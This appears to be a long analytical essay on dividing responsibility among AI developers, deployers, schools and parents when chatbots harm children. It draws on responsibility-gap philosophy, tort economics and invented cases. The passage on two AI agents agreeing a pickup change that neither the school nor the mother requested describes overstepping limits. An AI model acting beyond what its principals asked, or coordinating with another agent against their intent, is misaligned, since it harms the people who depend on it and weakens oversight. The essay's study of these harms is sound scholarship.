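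Stated limits on responsibility also give useful information. A parent who reads that the school's filter covers only school accounts learns that the phone is the family's concern. Even critics of the industry accept that users have some responsibilities. Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, agree that courts rightly penalised lawyers who cited false information generated by AI. They object to warnings used in place of a safer design, and ask why teenagers can freely use a companion app that is misleading enough to need a warning.

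The lawyers can do more with a warning than the teenagers can. A lawyer has the training, the time and a professional duty to check a citation. A lonely 14-year-old who reads that a chatbot is not a real person may believe it and keep talking. A disclaimer is therefore most defensible when the person left with a task knows about it and can do it. "We do not read alerts after 5 p.m., so call this number" meets that standard, but "Use is at your sole risk" does not, at least when the user is a child.

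CIPPIC's article proposes a duty shared by developers, legislators, parents and educators. It compares this to car safety, where governments require seat belts, manufacturers fit them, and adults teach children to use them. The comparison is good because each party has a definite task it can do. Without such tasks, a shared duty would give every party another reason to wait for the others.

### A harm that satisfies every disclaimer

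An invented case shows how the disclaimers combine. Leo is 14, and his school licenses a homework chatbot from a small company, which runs it on a large developer's model. His parents sign the consent form. Leo likes the chatbot, so he installs the developer's own app on his phone and enters a false year of birth. Throughout the winter, he tells the app at night that he is worthless, and it replies that his feelings make sense. By March he is too depressed to go to school.

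| Party | What it can truthfully say | Did it lack the power to act? | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | He lied about his age and had no permission | No. The conversations ran on its servers | Estimate his age, notice months of distress, steer him to help |
| Homework company | Our chatbot only did homework, and the school handled consent | Yes, over the other app | Little |
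| School | It happened at night, on his own phone | Yes, over the phone | Tell parents that pupils may move on to other chatbots; follow up his absences |
| Parents | We approved a homework tool and could not see the rest | Mostly, until they noticed a change in him | Ask him about it, and seek help once they were worried |

Every statement in the second column is true, but if all four were complete answers, nobody would have had to do anything while Leo got worse. On the question of power, the developer's answer fails outright. If it didn't know he was 14, that was largely because it had taken his word for his age. The homework company's answer succeeds, since it couldn't have known that the second app was on his phone. The school and the parents have good answers for December but weaker ones for March, when Leo was missing school and would not get out of bed, which gave them reason to ask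 what was wrong.

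## Telling one kind of responsibility gap from another

Nobody stopped the harm to Leo, and there may be several reasons why. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen it. Perhaps several people could have, but each left it to someone else to act. Or perhaps someone had a duty to act but lacked the means. Each of these failures needs a different remedy. Philosophers have written about responsibility gaps mainly in relation to machines that learn, while an older line of work looks at organisations.

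### The argument from learning machines

Matthias's *The responsibility gap* begins with how people divide responsibility for ordinary machines. If a man burns down his house with a candle he was using in the normal way, the fire is his responsibility. If the candle explodes, it is the manufacturer's, because no user expects a candle to do that. For a more complicated device, the operating manual divides responsibility in the same way. It describes what the machine will do, and an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the results.

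Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. The resulting argument has four steps.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns takes this knowledge and control away from both its maker and its operator.
3. The machine cannot bear responsibility itself.
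4. So when the machine causes harm through something it has learned, nobody is responsible.

Matthias spends most of his paper on the loss of knowledge and control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that nobody can read directly, so its maker can only test it from outside. Some systems also learn by trial and error while in use, so they make mistakes in normal operation and may change after the last test. A system that acts on its own may also do so where its maker cannot watch. One of his examples is a robot pet that learns to save battery power by galloping and runs into a small child at home. He asks whether responsibility lies with the manufacturer, the parents who switched it on, or nobody.

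Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and argues by elimination that nobody can fairly be held responsible. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the buyer that the aircraft might choose wrong targets, or if its choices no longer follow from their work. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care. The commander sent the aircraft but did not pick the target. The aircraft cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Either nobody answers to the victims or an officer takes the blame for something he could not control, and both outcomes are unfair. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons. Matthias thinks society will not give up learning machines, and asks for changes in law and moral practice instead.

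The choice looks much the same in a school as in the army. Either the parents of an injured child get no answer, or a teacher takes the blame for software she had no say over.

### Does the gap exist?

Several philosophers think AI does not create responsibility gaps. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold that people who use an autonomous system carelessly are still to blame for what it does. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility is a flexible set of practices that can be extended to new technology.

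In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) also starts from carelessness. He describes an engineer who sends out a vehicle she can neither control nor predict, without trying to find out what might go wrong, and it injures bystanders. The vehicle's unpredictability does not excuse her, since it was a reason to take more care. A gap can therefore open only where everyone took due care and the machine's autonomy still led to harm. Königs says that those who worry about such gaps have yet to specify when this happens. He also says that any real gaps would matter less than people fear, a claim Champagne (2025) rejects in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*.

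Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that some gaps exist and compare them to the collapse of a bridge whose builders took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comparison assumes a standard of reasonable care, which engineers have settled for bridges but nobody has yet settled for AI. They also object to leaving the standard to technical experts, who may sincerely believe that they did all anyone could expect. This objection is especially strong for products that children use. A company's engineers can measure how often a chatbot gives a wrong answer, but parents and child psychologists are at least as well placed to judge whether it should be talking to a 13-year-old at midnight.

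Some of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to an older dispute over how much reactions such as resentment should count. Someone who thinks responsibility is mainly about deserving resentment will find more gaps than someone who thinks it is mainly about owing an explanation.

### Answering without being at fault

Maximilian Kiener takes the second view. He discusses a real incident in which Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, suggested that a ten-year-old girl do something dangerous with a live electrical plug. Her mother heard and intervened. Kiener asks who would have been responsible if the girl had been hurt: Amazon, the parents who were not watching, or the authorities that allowed Alexa onto the market.

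Kiener's theory in *AI and Responsibility* could make several of them answerable at once. He borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but he still owes the family an account of what happened and some acknowledgement of his part in it. According to Kiener, people owe this whenever they caused or helped cause a harm they had an obligation to guard against. So many people help build and run an AI system that a harm usually leaves too many answerable people rather than too few. A family cannot question all of them, and questioning only a few would be arbitrary.

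In *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener argues that a suitably placed person can respond to a responsibility gap by declaring that they take on the duty to answer for the harm, even after it has happened. A school superintendent who tells parents "I will answer for this" then owes them an explanation. But the declaration cannot make the superintendent blameworthy, because blame requires fault. Kiener therefore rejects a proposal that military commanders should accept blame in advance for whatever their robots do. A school policy that makes "the supervising teacher" responsible for every reply a chatbot gives her class has the same defect, because it assigns her responsibility whether or not she was at fault.

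Kiener's approach would have given Emma's parents somebody to talk to, but it would not pay for her therapy or by itself change what the software can do. It also applies to people who caused a harm or contributed to it, and he leaves aside the difficult question of responsibility for omissions. Omissions, such as nobody reading an alert on a Saturday night, matter a great deal when a harm crosses settings.

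Other recent proposals divide responsibility among several parties. BetaNews reports in *Researchers say traditional blame models don't work when AI causes harm* that Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, argues in the journal *Topoi* for a duty shared by developers, users and, in some cases, AI systems themselves. The aim is to correct errors quickly, even when nobody intended or expected them. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, propose "shared responsibilization" for medicine. Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, think people and machines produce responsible action together in therapy.

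These proposals suit a harm with many contributors, and they put repair ahead of punishment. But giving the AI system a share of the responsibility is a mistake, because a chatbot cannot pay compensation, attend a meeting with parents or lose a licence, so no one would carry its share. An article on AIhub adds that explaining a failure by a system's "autonomous nature" draws attention away from the human decisions about its training, permissions and use.

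### Four gaps in one maths tutor

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They separate four responsibility gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An invented case shows how these differ. A district licenses an AI maths tutor that adjusts to each child, and pupils use it in class and on school tablets at home. Priya, who is ten, starts working on it late into the night.

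A culpability gap exists when something has gone wrong and nobody deserves blame for it. Suppose the tutor has learned that Priya works longest when it shows her how far she is behind her classmates. The company looked for this kind of pressure in trials with thousands of pupils and found none. Her teacher followed the instructions, and her parents saw a child who was keen on maths. Priya is exhausted and frightened of school, but the company, her teacher and her parents all took reasonable care.

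The moral accountability gap is about everyday explanations. At a parents' evening, Priya's father asks why she gets forty problems a night when her friend gets ten. Her teacher doesn't know, because the AI tutor sets the work and the teacher sees only a score. For the same reason, Priya's parents cannot explain her tiredness when the teacher asks about it. Both sides are willing to talk, but neither understands enough to give the other a useful reason.

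Public bodies owe more formal explanations, and these can fail independently of the others. Suppose the district uses the tutor's scores to decide who enters the advanced class, and Priya's parents complain to the school board. The board asks the district to explain, the district asks the company, and the company replies that its scoring method is a trade secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that this public accountability gap arises because officials who once met the public and used their own judgement now depend on programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose choices the public seldom sees.

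They call the duty to act active responsibility. A gap in it can arise when people do not realise that a duty is theirs. The tutor's product manager may sincerely believe that bedtime is a matter for parents, while the parents assume that a school product has a time limit. A gap can also arise when people know their duty but can do little about it. Priya's teacher can see on her screen that pupils are working at midnight, but she has 140 pupils and no power to change the settings.

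Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against expecting a single technical or legal fix to close all four gaps. If the company published a full explanation of the tutor's calculations, Priya's father might get his answer, but nobody would yet have the job of setting a time limit. A fund that paid her family would leave the tutor running as before.

### The problem of many hands

Organisations had responsibility gaps long before machine learning. In a 1980 article about government officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a public decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by what that person did, knew and could have done, because blaming whoever is at the top may punish someone who knew nothing, and blaming the whole organisation equally makes the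 worst contributor harder to identify. A trace of an AI harm likewise collects information about what each party did, knew and could have done.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied this thinking to computers. She listed four barriers to accountability, and all four are easy to find in schools.

- **Many hands.** A developer, a software company, a district administrator and a teacher each have some part in what a pupil sees on a school laptop.
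- **Bugs.** People accept that software always has faults, so they treat a harmful one as bad luck. The notice under many chatbots that AI can make mistakes encourages the same attitude.
- **The computer as scapegoat.** A member of staff tells a parent that "the system flagged him", as though no one had bought the system or chosen what it flags.
- **Ownership without liability.** Companies claim full rights over their software while disclaiming responsibility for its effects, as OpenAI does when its terms leave users to rely on ChatGPT at their own risk.

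Studies of AI supply chains, the series of companies whose work goes into one product, show how the problem has grown. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers, many of whom worked on one component that others would build into something else. These engineers often thought that dealing with harm to the final user was outside their power or their job. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh (2023) describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a party can no longer see what others are doing. A small company that makes a homework chatbot may not know how its supplier trained the model or when the supplier will change it, and the supplier may not know that the chatbot's users are eleven years old.

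This differs from the culpability gap in Priya's case, where everyone took reasonable care. In a many-hands case, each person may have made a small mistake, none serious enough to explain the result. Someone who looked only for a single guilty person would miss both kinds of gap and would probably blame whoever was easiest to find.

### Teachers and parents as moral crumple zones

That person is usually the one closest to the harm. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" after studying accidents in aviation and at a nuclear plant. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a later example, in which an Uber test car in automated mode hit and killed a pedestrian after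 a failure in its sensing system. The legal process focused on the operator sitting in the car.

A teacher can end up in the same position. A district buys a chatbot, and its policy requires a teacher to supervise all use, but she has thirty pupils on thirty screens and other work to do. If the chatbot gives one pupil dangerous advice, she has failed to supervise under the policy. The policy also lets the district truthfully tell the company that there was human oversight.

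Parents may be even more exposed to blame, because they get the job without training or pay, and sometimes without knowing it. Suppose a company adds a page where parents can see a weekly summary of their child's chats, and announces it in an email that most parents never open. After a child comes to harm, the company can say that the information was there. The parents are then at fault on paper when they are least able to dispute it, and many will blame themselves anyway.

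People in a crumple zone are not always innocent. A teacher who read an alert about a pupil and deleted it had control at that point and deserves blame for deleting it. The useful comparison is between how much a person could have changed and how much of the blame they receive.

### Which account fits a harm that crosses settings?

In most of the cases so far, the machine's learning explains little of the harm. The app in Almendralejo produced fake nude images because its makers built it to do that. If Adam Raine's parents are right, people decided to instruct the chatbot to keep talking. Google chose to put AI Mode into a search engine that schools were already using. A family may be able to show that such a decision made the harm more likely without knowing how the model arrives at its replies.

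Chatbots also fit the argument badly for technical reasons. Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning in use and act where nobody can watch them. A typical chatbot adapts to what a user types and may remember earlier conversations, but its underlying model usually stays the same until the developer replaces it. The conversations take place on a company's servers, where they can be monitored. In Sparrow's comparison, the chatbot is like a child still in its parents' care.

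The company can also often foresee the harm. Saha and colleagues cite an evaluation in which companion chatbots responded inappropriately in nearly 80% of simulated crises, such as a teenager describing suicidal thoughts or a sexual assault, and directed the user to help in only 10%. In a separate 2025 test on conversations between young people and AI, the best automated moderation system missed about one in three risky exchanges. Anyone who offered a companion chatbot to teenagers after those results came out had good reason to expect harm.

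Matthias replies to this in a footnote. He grants that a maker can predict errors statistically, but says this does not help decide who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that the machine will avoid a particular error. This is a fair point about blame for a single bad reply, but a much less convincing argument about the duty to act. A swimming pool manager employs lifeguards because she does not know which child will get into difficulty, or on which day. If nearly 80% of test crises go badly, the company does not need to know which child will be next before it improves the product or keeps children off it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci go further, arguing that people who knowingly release a system they cannot adequately predict can be to blame for that choice.

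Where a harm was foreseeable, then, the argument's second premise, that learning has removed everyone's knowledge and control, no longer holds. Several parties each controlled part of the path to the child, but nobody had clearly given any of them the duty to block it. The organisational account describes this situation better, as does the active responsibility gap, which applies to people who do not know that a duty is theirs or cannot carry it out. Saha and colleagues found the same pattern in research on protection. For most of the risks to young people in the studies they reviewed, researchers had proposed a safeguard but nobody had built one, and few of the existing safeguards had been tested.

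Readers of the philosophical debate should check which gap a writer means. Königs counts only cases in which nobody is responsible because a machine is autonomous, and he sets aside the problem of many hands. On his definition, most harms that cross home and school do not involve responsibility gaps. He says that some of his findings will probably carry over to the problem of many hands, but his arguments are about autonomous machines, so each one needs checking before it is applied to these harms. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

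### Where the learning-machine argument keeps its force

The argument still holds for some harms, including the first of their kind. Before anyone had seen a teenager become dependent on a chatbot, a careful company might have tested every reply for dangerous content and never thought to examine the effect of six months of kind replies. That excuse soon stops applying, because the harm becomes foreseeable once the company has learned of a few cases, or would have learned of them with proper monitoring.

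It may also apply when separate AI systems deal with each other. Suppose a school uses an AI agent to handle messages about collecting pupils, and a mother uses another company's agent to manage her calendar. The two agents exchange messages and settle on a change of plan that neither the school nor the mother asked for, and a seven-year-old waits alone at the gate for an hour. Each company tested its own agent carefully, but neither could test it against every agent it might deal with. This case is much closer to the robot pet than most chatbot cases are, and cases like it will become more common as families and schools hand routine tasks to agents. Even so, the school could have required a member of staff to confirm any change of plan.

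Finally, the argument can hold for one party but not another. Emma's parents say they did not know that her laptop gave her access to an AI system, and they could not have predicted what it would write to her. Their lack of knowledge and control is a good excuse for them, but it does not excuse Google just because the same software was involved. Sparrow moves responsibility to the buyer once the maker has disclosed a system's limits. A developer might want to say the same to a school, but a small school district cannot test an AI model as thoroughly as an army can test a weapon before accepting it.

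### Matching the remedy to the gap

A harm can involve several gaps, so a district or court may need more than one row of this table. Each row gives the kind of remedy but not a rule for choosing who must provide it.

| Kind of gap | How to recognise it | Remedy it needs | What would not close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable behaviour by a learning system | Every party took due care, and no earlier case or test gave a warning | Compensation that does not depend on fault, and a duty to report the case so that the next one is foreseeable | A search for a culprit |
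| Culpability with many hands | Several people made small mistakes, and none explains the harm alone | Liability for the organisations, and a judgement of each person by what they knew and could do | Dismissing one employee |
| Moral accountability | The people whom the family asks do not understand the system | A named person who must answer and has access to the facts | A payment without an explanation |
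| Public accountability | A public body cannot justify a decision because a supplier keeps the reasons secret | Contracts that require disclosure, and a board or regulator that can demand it | A general leaflet about how AI works |
| Active responsibility: nobody knows that the duty is theirs | Each party sincerely thought that another was dealing with it | A written duty for a specific party | A statement that everyone shares responsibility |
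| Active responsibility: the party knows but cannot act | The person with the duty lacks time, money, skill or authority | Resources and authority, or a transfer of the duty | More training or a sterner policy |
| Supply chain out of sight | A party could have acted, but did not know what another had changed or found | A duty to pass on changes, known risks and incidents | A duty on the party that is left uninformed |
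| Moral crumple zone | The person who takes the blame had little control | Moving the duty, and the liability, to whoever had the control | Asking the same person to be more careful |
| A culprit out of reach | Someone is clearly to blame but is anonymous, abroad or unable to pay | Action by parties that can still be reached, such as app stores and payment companies | Another rule that binds only the culprit |

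## Choosing a rule for who must act

When several parties could prevent a harm, a legislator or district needs a rule for choosing which of them must act. Philosophers have developed such rules mainly for poverty and exploitation abroad, where many people could help and each can plausibly wait for the others. Lawyers and economists have developed such rules for accidents. Different rules can give the duty to different parties in the same case.

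### Cause, capacity and community

The most familiar rule is that whoever contributed to the harm must act. This seems fair and gives everyone a reason to be careful. But it works badly when there are many contributors, when the parties dispute the cause (as in Emma's case), or when the company that caused the harm has closed.

The rule is easier to apply to decisions than to whole companies. Hilbert describes a chatbot that does not react when a user writes about a school shooting and then searches for a map of a particular high school and for local gun stores. If the company that designed the chat interface removed the system's memory between messages, Hilbert would shift responsibility from the model's developer towards that company.

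People's judgements of who caused a harm can also shift towards the victim. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in invented cases such as a voice-cloning scam. At first they could divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself, and 36% gave the AI a share in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Part of this is arithmetic, because scaling up the remaining shares in proportion adds a little to each. After allowing for that, the shift remained in 26 of 95 judgements. None of the cases involved a child using AI at school, but a child harmed by a chatbot is usually both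 the victim and the user.

The political philosopher David Miller treats cause as one of several connections that can give a nation a duty to help people in need. In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks explains that, on Miller's theory, a nation may have to help because it caused the need, is to blame for it, has benefited from it, is able to help, or shares a community with the people affected. Miller illustrates the last of these with a missing child. Everyone has some reason to join the search, and the child's parents have a further one. No connection outranks the others, and Miller says that "there is no algorithm" for weighing them.

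Capacity is the most useful of these connections for prevention. *The Capacity to Aid*, a 2019 blog post on Miller's work, gives the example of the strongest swimmer on a beach, who seems to have the greatest duty to save a drowning child. Miller worries that capacity mixes up how effectively someone can act with how much of a burden acting would be. A mother in the next room may be the person best able to interrupt her son's conversation with a chatbot at eleven at night. But she may have an early shift, and sitting up every night would be a far greater burden on her than a software change would be on the company.

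A serious objection to Miller's theory, which Brooks raises in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, is that a state could be to blame for suffering elsewhere and still have no duty to remedy it. Similarly, a school with three counsellors might end up repairing the damage done by a company that carries on as before. Relying on community ties has a different weakness, because a foster child who has changed schools twice this year has few of them.

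Relying on intuition also leaves open how much responsibility each party should bear. In 84% of comparisons in the mock-juror study, people gave at least as much fault to the party with more obligation and capacity to prevent the harm. When two parties were equal on these points, their shares came within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. People may therefore agree on who should do most but disagree about how much, which is a problem for anyone writing a contract.

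### Protecting those who depend on you

In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), Goodin starts from the common view that people owe most to their family, friends and colleagues, while strangers get what is left over. He argues that these special duties come from the other person's dependence. If someone's interests depend on my choices, I have a duty to protect those interests, and the duty is stronger the more they depend on me.

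People always depend on a particular party for a particular thing. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post about the book, therefore asks who is vulnerable, to whom, under what threat, and what power that party has over the outcome. In the invented case of Leo, who confided in a chatbot all winter, these questions give each party a different duty. He depends on his parents for care, on his school to notice his absences, and on the developer for what the chatbot writes to him.

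*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* describes the main rival view, that people acquire special duties only by taking them on, as with a promise or contract. A developer could say that it never agreed to look after anyone. This is a weak reply from a company that designed its chatbot for people to confide in, because the company invited them to depend on it. Promises are also a poor model for the clearest duties, those of parents, since, as *Parental Responsibility* notes, parents do not generally choose their children.

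A more serious problem is that young children depend on their parents for almost everything, including protection from products that parents cannot inspect or change. A law that assigned duties by dependence alone would give parents most of them and make parents moral crumple zones, blamed for failures they had little control over.

### Power and benefit in a shared structure

In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, Young (2005) wrote about clothes made in sweatshops. A factory owner can say that competition leaves no money for better wages or ventilation, while the retailer can say that it does not own the factory. The American chain J.C. Penney bought from more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries.

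Young still applies the ordinary search for a guilty party, which she calls the liability model, to managers who break the law or abuse workers. But punishing them does not absolve the companies and shoppers whose money keeps the system going. She adds a "social connection model", in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a duty to change it, even if they deserve no blame. The duty is forward-looking, and people can carry it out only by acting together. Those with more power over the process have a greater duty. Young also observes that the companies with the most power and those that benefit may be far removed from the people harmed.

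Her account suits AI supply chains well because it gives a reason why a developer that never deals with a school should still help to protect its pupils. It also explains some of the blame-shifting after a harm, since people who feel accused usually try to blame someone else.

Young herself raises the main objection, that a duty shared by everyone leaves unclear whether everyone owes the same amount and how people with limited time should choose what to do. In later work, she suggested considering each party's power, privilege, interest in change and ability to act with others. In *Taking responsibility responsibly*, Erck considers whether the duty only requires people to do something, whatever it is. A regulator could hardly enforce such a duty, because almost any small effort would satisfy it.

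### What people said about a lost robot

Moxie was a companion robot sold to teach children social skills. Its maker, Embodied, ran short of money and shut the service down, and parents posted videos of their children crying and begging for someone to save it. In *I don't Want You to Die*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed 72 American adults a four-minute video made from four of these clips. Participants chose the parties they held responsible from a list or added their own, then explained in writing why they chose them and what each party should have done.

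Participants named the robot company most often, and many also named the developers, marketers, parents or government. They faulted the company's finances and its failure to let the robot work without the company's servers. They expected parents to limit the child's time with Moxie and explain that it was not alive. Democrats emphasised the company and government action more, while Republicans emphasised parents more. Participants with children wrote about how to help a child through the loss, while those without children often criticised the decision to buy the robot. Participants were almost evenly divided on whether the service should have had to continue, and many were unsure.

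The study shows which arguments people find natural, but it is weak evidence of how common each view is. Of the 70 people who gave their background, only 14 were Democrats and 16 were Republicans, and the study recruited no one as a member of an affected family. It also let participants tick more than one responsible party from a list, which makes it easy to answer that responsibility is shared.

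The duty to act often falls on the same party whether it is assigned to whoever caused the harm or to whoever can help, but in this case the two rules gave different answers after the shutdown. Embodied had caused the distress but could do little about it once it had closed. Its late attempt at a remedy, free software for running the robot at home, needed technical skills that most families lacked. Parents had not caused the shutdown, but they could comfort their children. At the design stage, the company was the party able to help, because it could have built in some offline functions or put money aside. Yang and colleagues suggest requiring insurance or a reserve fund before such a product goes on sale, so that the party causing the harm will still be able to pay.

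### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A loss should therefore usually fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that could prevent the harm at the lowest cost, because that party then has a reason to prevent it.

Several recent works apply this reasoning to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places liability on the party that can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could reduce it, any that face no liability will tend to spend too little on prevention. According to the same work, current rules often expose the human supervisor who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. Opinion pieces usually make a simpler argument. CIPPIC's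 article, for example, says that developers can best anticipate harms because they design the systems and profit from them.

Finding the cheapest avoider takes information that a court or district may not have. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed the easier question of which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the result. For a chatbot, that party is usually the developer or the deployer, which can test the product and see how thousands of users respond.

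A stronger objection is that the cheapest avoider may be the victim. The girls in Almendralejo could perhaps have prevented the fake nude images with almost no effort by never posting a photograph of themselves, but few people would say they had the duty to act.

### A worked example

The economic rule is to choose the set of precautions that makes this total as small as possible:

**total cost = cost of the precautions + expected harm that remains**

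Expected harm is the number of incidents expected in a year multiplied by the average cost of each. A precaution is worth adding if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents, given the precautions already in place. The American judge Learned Hand used the same comparison in 1947 to decide whether a party had been careless.

A hypothetical district of 50,000 pupils expects five severe AI-related incidents a year, at an average cost of $1 million each. Its expected harm is $5 million a year.

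The developer can prevent 60% of the incidents for $0.4 million, perhaps by detecting distress that builds up over many conversations. This avoids $3 million of harm and leaves $2 million. The school can prevent 30% of the rest for $0.5 million, perhaps by paying staff to read alerts at night and weekends. This avoids another $0.6 million and leaves $1.4 million. Parents can prevent 40% of what remains, or $0.56 million, if each family spends an hour a month reviewing the child's use of AI. With one pupil per family and an hour valued at $20, their time costs 50,000 × 12 × $20, or $12 million.

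| Who acts | Cost of precautions | Harm that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $5.00 million | $5.00 million |
| Developer | $0.40 million | $2.00 million | $2.40 million |
| Developer and school | $0.90 million | $1.40 million | $2.30 million |
| Developer, school and parents | $12.90 million | $0.84 million | $13.74 million |

The first two precautions prevent more harm than they cost, but the third, the parents' precaution, does not. Each family would spend time worth $240 a year to prevent an average of $11.20 in harm, so it would be worth the cost only if an hour of the parents' time were worth less than about 93 cents. This is a reason not to require the hour from every family, though many parents will still want to spend it because talking with a child has other benefits.

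The value of one party's precaution depends on what the others do. If the developer did nothing, the school's precaution would prevent 30% of $5 million, or $1.5 million, easily justifying its cost. Once the developer has acted, the benefit of the school's precaution exceeds its cost by only $0.1 million.

### Why splitting the liability weakens prevention

Suppose a legislature divides liability equally among the developer, the school and the parents. Each now pays a third of whatever harm occurs.

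The developer still acts, because its precaution costs $0.4 million and cuts its own bill by $1 million. The school's precaution would still prevent $0.6 million of harm, but the school would save only a third of that, $0.2 million. The precaution costs $0.5 million, so the school drops it. The district then has an average of 2 severe incidents a year instead of 1.4, and the total cost rises from $2.3 million to $2.4 million. No party has been careless by its own accounts, since each compared its own costs with its own savings.

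Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed the general problem. When people share what they produce together, each bears the full cost of their own effort but receives only part of the benefit, so each does too little. An individual has the right incentive only if the whole of any gain or loss falls on that person. But a team's shares must add up to 100%, a condition that Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, call "budget balance", so its members cannot each have a 100% share.

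In the district's case, no division of the liability makes both the school and the developer act, even if the parents pay nothing. The school's precaution costs $0.5 million and prevents $0.6 million of harm, so the school will act only if it pays at least 83% of the harm. If the school acts, the developer's precaution costs $0.4 million and prevents $2.1 million of harm, so the developer needs a share of at least 19%. These shares add up to 102%.

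Holmstrom's solution is to drop the requirement that the shares add up to 100% and have an outsider administer the scheme. A regulator could charge the developer and the school $1 million each for every severe incident, give $1 million to the family and keep the rest. Both would then act, but they would also have a strong reason to hide incidents, which is dangerous when the regulator depends on them for reports.

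### Restoring the incentive with a standard of care

A legislature can instead require each party to take a specific precaution and penalise it for failing. In the example, the law would require the school to have staff read alerts at weekends. A school that didn't do this would be negligent, meaning it had not taken reasonable care, and would owe at least the $0.6 million of harm that the precaution would have prevented. The school would obey because obeying would cost only $0.5 million.

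*Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998), an encyclopedia entry on harms with several defendants, treats negligence separately from strict liability. A school under strict liability pays its share of every incident however careful it has been, so its incentive to take care stays weak, whereas under negligence it can avoid paying altogether by meeting the standard of care.

The $0.1 million margin is thin, and families may be unable to prove that weekend staff would have prevented a particular incident. If they could prove it only half the time, the school would expect to pay $0.3 million and would drop the precaution again. An inspector would only need to check the staffing rota. Even with the equal split, an expected fine of more than $0.3 million a year would change the school's decision. A negligence rule also leaves families with the remaining $1.4 million of harm when everyone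 has been careful, so compensating them requires a separate arrangement.

A standard for the school or the deployer alone can backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general AI system, a company that adapts it, and a regulator that sets a minimum level of safety for either or both. Suppose that without regulation the developer would bring a product's safety score to 50 and a homework company would raise it to 100. A regulator then requires the homework company to reach 90. The developer can now spend nothing on safety, because the homework company has to reach 90 on its own to stay in the market. The finished product's score falls from 100 to 90, and the homework company pays for all the safety work. Standards for both parties can prevent this, and in some cases leave both better off.

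Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, does not find the backfiring effect in a model with several competing companies and different assumptions about the cost of safety. But the developer may still invest too little, because it does not receive the full benefit of making its model safer. Minimum standards raise investment in safety, although strict ones reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Both models assume profit-maximising businesses, which public schools are not, so they are better evidence about developers and deployers than about districts.

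Standards also have a practical justification in a competitive market. Young notes that a legal minimum protects decent employers from rivals who undercut them. A homework company that pays for safety needs the same protection from a cheaper rival that does not.

### What the calculation leaves out

**Rights.** The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them or whether anyone may impose them. If the school's precaution cost $0.7 million, a district that followed the formula would reject it and accept 0.6 more severe incidents a year. Parents could reasonably answer that their child has a right to protection that does not depend on a difference of $0.1 million.

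**Children's privacy.** Suppose software that reads every private message on pupils' own phones could halve the remaining $1.4 million of harm for $0.2 million. The formula would strongly favor buying it because the total leaves out 50,000 children's loss of privacy. Putting a price on that loss would help a little, but any price would be largely a guess.

Families differ widely from the average of one hour at $20. A single parent with three children and a night job has a harder time finding the hour, and a parent who does not read English may get little from it. If each parent's time were valued at their wage, the poorest parents would look like the cheapest cost avoiders and would receive the most work.

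The developer's precaution is worth taking as long as the district expects more than about 0.67 incidents a year, so the case for it holds even if an estimate of five is much too high. The school's precaution is worth taking only if the district expects at least 4.2, so a district that expected four incidents instead of five would reject it. One year's records could not reliably distinguish an average of four from an average of five. Even if the true average is five and the incidents are independent, the yearly count will fall between two and eight in about nine years out of ten.

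A developer's fix may also protect pupils in many other districts, which lowers its cost per pupil, while the school's night staff protect only its own pupils. Counting the pupils in other districts would strengthen the case for starting with the developer.

### An order for combining the rules

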